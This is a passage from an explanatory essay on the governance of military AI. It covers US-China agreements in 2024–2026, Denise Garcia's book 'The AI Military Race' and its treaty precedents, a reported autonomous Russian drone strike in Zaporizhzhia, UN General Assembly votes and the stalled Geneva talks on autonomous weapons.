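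| Nuclear launch | AI should make no decisions about warfare | Only people should authorise a launch |
| Early warning of attack | Fears that AI will cause false alarms | Wants AI to help eliminate false alarms |
| Talks | Permanent dialogue that includes people outside government | Regular talks with China between military, diplomatic and security officials |
| Checks | Transparency and outside oversight | Trusts the Pentagon's procedures and wants research on verifying treaties |

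The row on early warning comes from a footnote in which the commissioners accept that AI "should assist" in detecting launches and cross-checking sensors. Both sides have a point. Software that compares several sensors could catch a fault in one of them, but nuclear attacks are so rare that there are almost no real examples to train it on. A promise that only people may order a launch does not address this disagreement, because those people would still depend on the software's output.

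The serious disputes are about whether to ban autonomous weapons and how fast to move on military AI. They are connected, since a government that expects to need autonomous weapons soon will not want to agree to a ban. A supporter of the commission could accept most of Garcia's 2026 list, except perhaps the outside oversight, and still want the Pentagon to move faster.

### What the two governments have done

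The United States and China have since taken up some of the ideas Garcia and the NSCAI share. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. This was close to the promise the commission had wanted from China. Little further cooperation followed for more than a year.

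Donald Trump and Xi reopened the subject in Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed on talks about AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was a protocol to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (quoted in Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). That is sensible to discuss, but it concerns terrorists and criminals, not the two countries' armed forces.

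The first dialogue took place in September during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The commission had wanted soldiers and diplomats to take part. Such talks can still be useful to a government that distrusts the other side. Former officials argued that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses in AI (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026).

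Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, the White House said (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November and took its name from the Trump administration's term for AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, much like the exchange Horowitz and Scharre described. But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

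The incident channel is the nearest thing so far to a Cold War-style confidence-building measure. A timely call could stop a misunderstanding from growing. But Bessent spoke of warnings about serious incidents involving a country's AI models, and it is unclear whether that covers a stray military drone or a false alarm at a headquarters. In mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

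The two leaders discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At least in its wording, this goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

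It is hard to know how much weight to give the agreement. Bessent described it in a television interview, and the Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to ensure AI "always remains under human control", but the report mentions no agreement on military decisions. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the arrangement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

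Bessent's wording is also imprecise. "Any military decisions" covers far more than "major military actions", and a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Human officers approved the strike on the school in Minab, so it would have satisfied the agreement as he described it. Both governments in the invented crisis over the island would have satisfied it too, because people gave every order. As a signal, the promise is close to the bare promise in the worked example, which a racing state would make as readily as a restrained one.

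Both governments are still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for such regulation, its foreign ministry said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

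## How did the argument grow into the 2023 book, and what has happened since?

In *The AI Military Race*, which Oxford University Press published in 2023, Garcia keeps the two main points of her 2021 pieces: the United States should not revive the Cold War, and people must stay in control of the use of force. She adds a theory of how countries come to cooperate. She wants much more than talks between Washington and Beijing, and her central demand is a treaty on autonomous weapons.

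This demand is narrower than the 2021 warning, which covered the whole effort to build AI into the armed forces. As Allison Pytlak explains in Global Policy's *Book Review*, Garcia does not treat military AI as a problem in itself. She worries most about weapons whose software selects and attacks targets without adequate human involvement. A government could sign a treaty against those weapons and keep using AI for almost everything else.

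### How cooperation is supposed to work

Garcia builds her theory from three terms. Common good governance means that governments and other bodies jointly create global public goods, which benefit all peoples. Humanity's security is the purpose of this work. Garcia links it to human dignity and respect for future generations, and the term puts the safety of people everywhere ahead of the advantage of any one state. Transnational networked cooperation is the method, in which scientists, campaigners, international organisations and governments work on a shared problem across borders. In her view it has five requirements:

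1. Authoritative knowledge about the problem.
2. Precautionary governing frameworks, meaning rules that apply before anyone has proved the full extent of the harm.
3. Epistemic communities, the academic term for networks of experts who share an understanding of a problem and advise governments on it.
4. Transnational advocacy networks, such as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.
5. Cooperation to promote urgency, so that governments act soon.

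The book's concluding chapter, *A global framework to govern military AI* (Garcia, 2023), turns these ideas into a programme with three pillars. The first is an international norm that AI should serve peaceful purposes. It includes the treaty on autonomous weapons and the idea of AI as a "global common", like the oceans. The comparison is awkward because nobody owns the high seas, while companies own most of the leading AI systems. Garcia wrote in 2026 that private companies control the development and deployment of AI. Treating AI as a common would mean taking some of that control away from them, which may be harder than agreeing on a weapons treaty.

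The second pillar is risk assessment and precaution. Governments would study whether military AI could destabilise relations between the major powers, and would act on that risk as a common concern of humanity. But precaution can also be used to argue against restraint. The NSCAI thought falling behind was the greater risk, and a planner who fears Chinese drone swarms could justify building American ones first as a precaution.

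The third pillar consists of lessons from earlier cooperation. Garcia looks at the law of the sea, the repair of the ozone layer, the Arctic and Antarctica, outer space and the prohibition of nuclear tests, and then at past limits on weapons and methods of warfare.

Pytlak, who directs the cyber programme at the Stimson Center, calls the book a valuable contribution. She praises Garcia for clearly explaining ideas such as meaningful human control, for acknowledging opposing views, and for describing the negotiations as someone who took part in them. But she finds the book slightly repetitive, and warns that readers who want a wider account of military AI may find its focus on autonomous weapons limiting.

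Pytlak is a sympathetic reader. She once sat on the steering committee of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose work Garcia highlights in the book. A reviewer closer to the NSCAI would probably have asked more about enforcement. But Pytlak's reservation about the narrow focus has held up well. The software behind the targeting in Iran was a decision-support system, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover. Garcia made such systems the main subject of her 2026 chapter.

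### Do the precedents fit?

Past agreements support Garcia's case only if the conditions that made them work also apply to military AI. The comparison depends on whether other countries could detect a violation, whether the banned thing had a substitute, and whether the major powers gave up anything they valued.

The ozone agreement does well on the first two counts. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. CFCs spread through the atmosphere, so scientists can measure them without entering factories. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Chemical companies could also develop substitutes, and the treaty restricted trade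 with countries that stayed out. The major powers gave up a profitable product but no military advantage, and the United States expected the health benefits to far exceed the cost.

The chemical weapons ban is closer to what Garcia wants, because governments gave up a weapon. The 1993 convention prohibits possession as well as use. International inspectors check compliance by looking for stockpiles and factories and testing soil or blood for traces of banned chemicals, but they still miss things. They verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities in Syria, but in September 2024 they still could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. Inspectors also depend on governments to punish the violations they find. That December, the General Assembly passed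 a resolution condemning the use of chemical weapons in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia and the United Kingdom since 2012, with Russia and China among the nine countries that voted against it.

Gas was easy to replace, since explosives can do most of what it does. The United States and Russia did give up very large stockpiles, though slowly. Both missed an extended deadline in 2012. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

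Even old agreements can weaken. In December 2024 Russia also voted against a resolution affirming that parties to the Outer Space Treaty must not put nuclear weapons in orbit, although it may have objected to other parts of the text.

### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that AI alone had guided it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence. The drone was flying in a group of about six, which had cameras but no antennas and transmitted no radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside them. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so investigators could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course, and they said its code showed what kinds of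 targets it had learned to attack. They believe an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it picks the final target, for instance a propane tank, on its own.

If this account is right, the drone was an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. The evidence for autonomy is fairly strong, because a drone without an antenna cannot take orders by radio. But almost all the evidence comes from one side in the war. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. Its reporters saw the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones from the attack and photographed the computers inside, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

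The case does not show that the software mistook people for a target. The drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). A drone with a human pilot could have crashed too. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime, but people made that choice when they trained the drones to look for fuel and sent them to a petrol station in a city. The case supports Garcia more clearly on what happened after the launch, when the victims were running for shelter and nobody could have called the drone off.

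Moffett calls this the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians. Ukraine is testing drones that choose their own targets in Crimea, and no deaths have been reported. According to the Associated Press, activists say armed forces have used such drones in a few places but not yet widely.

The wreckage also suggests that a ban on using autonomous weapons may be easier to check than a ban on owning them. An inspector cannot tell from the outside what a drone's software will do, but investigators in Zaporizhzhia could apparently work out afterwards what it had done. They were lucky, though, that some drones failed to explode and that the computer was not encrypted. An army that wanted to hide a violation could encrypt the software and fit an antenna the drone did not need.

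Russia and Ukraine already make wide use of the best substitute, drones that lock onto a target after a human operator has chosen it. The method doesn't work when jamming cuts the radio link before the drone has found a target, which is when an army most wants autonomy.

The major powers also believe they would lose more by giving up autonomous weapons than they did by giving up CFCs or poison gas. The Pentagon wants to dominate military AI, and Russia has reportedly used these drones in a war it is still fighting. The parts would be hard to control too. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that the Nvidia computers cost a few hundred dollars and that buyers can get them through resale markets, although the company does not sell them in Russia. On all three counts, military AI is a harder case than the ozone layer. It is also a harder case than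 chemical weapons, although a ban on use could borrow from the way inspectors investigate gas attacks.

### Summits and resolutions

In her 2026 chapter, Garcia follows three diplomatic efforts: summits on responsible military AI, UN General Assembly resolutions, and the Geneva treaty talks.

The summits require the least of governments because the principles they produced are voluntary. Middle powers and small states lead them. Garcia discusses the 2023 and 2024 summits and values the meetings for bringing more countries into the debate. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, also contains voluntary principles. Washington's support for the declaration shows that it will accept some common standards when nobody can enforce them.

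The General Assembly's resolutions do not bind anyone either, but they show where countries stand. The Assembly votes on each one twice, first in its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, and then in a plenary meeting, which makes the decision. Garcia writes that the first resolution on autonomous weapons received 164 votes in December 2023, but that was the committee's count on 1 November, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). The plenary count was 152, according to Podar's *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (2024). Garcia also gives 165 votes to 2 for a "second resolution" in November 2024. This appears to be another committee count, and it was for a separate resolution on military AI in general.

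The table gives votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Resolution | First Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 in favour |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |

The plenary figure for autonomous weapons in 2025 comes from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and the committee figure from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The two counts can differ without any government changing its mind. In 2024, the total rose from 161 to 166 because five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, added their votes in the plenary. Support has stayed at about the same level since. In October 2026, the committee's count was 163, according to Stop Killer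 Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

In the 2024 plenary, Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons. China abstained, as did India, Israel and Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch's *killer robots un vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). The United States was in neither group, so it either voted in favour or did not vote.

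By late 2025 the United States had taken a harder line. In the First Committee, it and Russia opposed a general resolution on military AI, which passed by 166 votes to 5, and another on AI in nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Britain and France joined them in voting against the nuclear resolution in the plenary, but China did not, the United Nations reported. That resolution demanded human control and oversight, which sounds much like the promise the NSCAI had recommended and Biden had made with Xi a year earlier. The resolution also looked forward to the elimination of all nuclear weapons, which a nuclear power might have objected to, so the vote doesn't prove that Washington has dropped the principle of human control, though it does show that support for a principle may not extend to a resolution that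 contains it.

### The treaty talks in Geneva

The Geneva talks matter most for Garcia's book because they could produce the treaty she wants. They seemed to make progress in early September 2026, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards treaty talks, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). More than 70 states wanted to move on to negotiations. In November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged delegates to work towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as quoted by Deen (2026) in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

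Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed that the November conference should launch negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. A clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and halfway through the week Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the important wording in square brackets, which usually mark disagreement. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the text called for states only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and no longer mentioned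 prohibitions.

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and presents the result as a defeat. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though she conceded one could see the glass as half empty. The wording supports Løvold's view because it leaves open whether the result will be binding, and any state can still block it in 2028.

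His headline blames Russia and the United States equally, but the specific objections he reports from the last night were Russia's. He says the Americans helped weaken the text earlier, and he does not accuse China of doing so. This fits poorly with the idea of a cold war between Washington and Beijing, where one would expect each to be the main obstacle to the other's proposals. China may have had no need to object, though, while others objected.

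The failure also exposes a weakness in Garcia's theory, because her five conditions take little account of what a powerful state stands to lose. The campaign for a treaty already meets four of them: it has expert knowledge, a network of specialists, an international advocacy coalition and a secretary-general who set a 2026 deadline for starting negotiations. It lacks the precautionary framework, which is roughly what the treaty would provide. In November, what a powerful state stood to lose seems to have counted for more than the other four conditions together. Garcia calls the conditions requirements and does not promise that they are enough, so the failure in Geneva does not refute her.

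Garcia suggests that supporters of a treaty could now bypass the states blocking it by moving the talks to the General Assembly, where a two-thirds majority would be enough. If all 193 members voted for or against, that would take 129 votes. The 98 supporters in Geneva would fall short, but many more countries have backed the annual resolutions. She warns that the major military powers might not accept the result.

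Governments that had lost patience with the talks in Geneva similarly negotiated the bans on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 elsewhere, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Both treaties led many members to destroy their stocks. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since decided to leave the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. An autonomous weapons treaty without the major powers would face the same pressure, and it would not bind Russia, which reportedly sent the drones to Zaporizhzhia.
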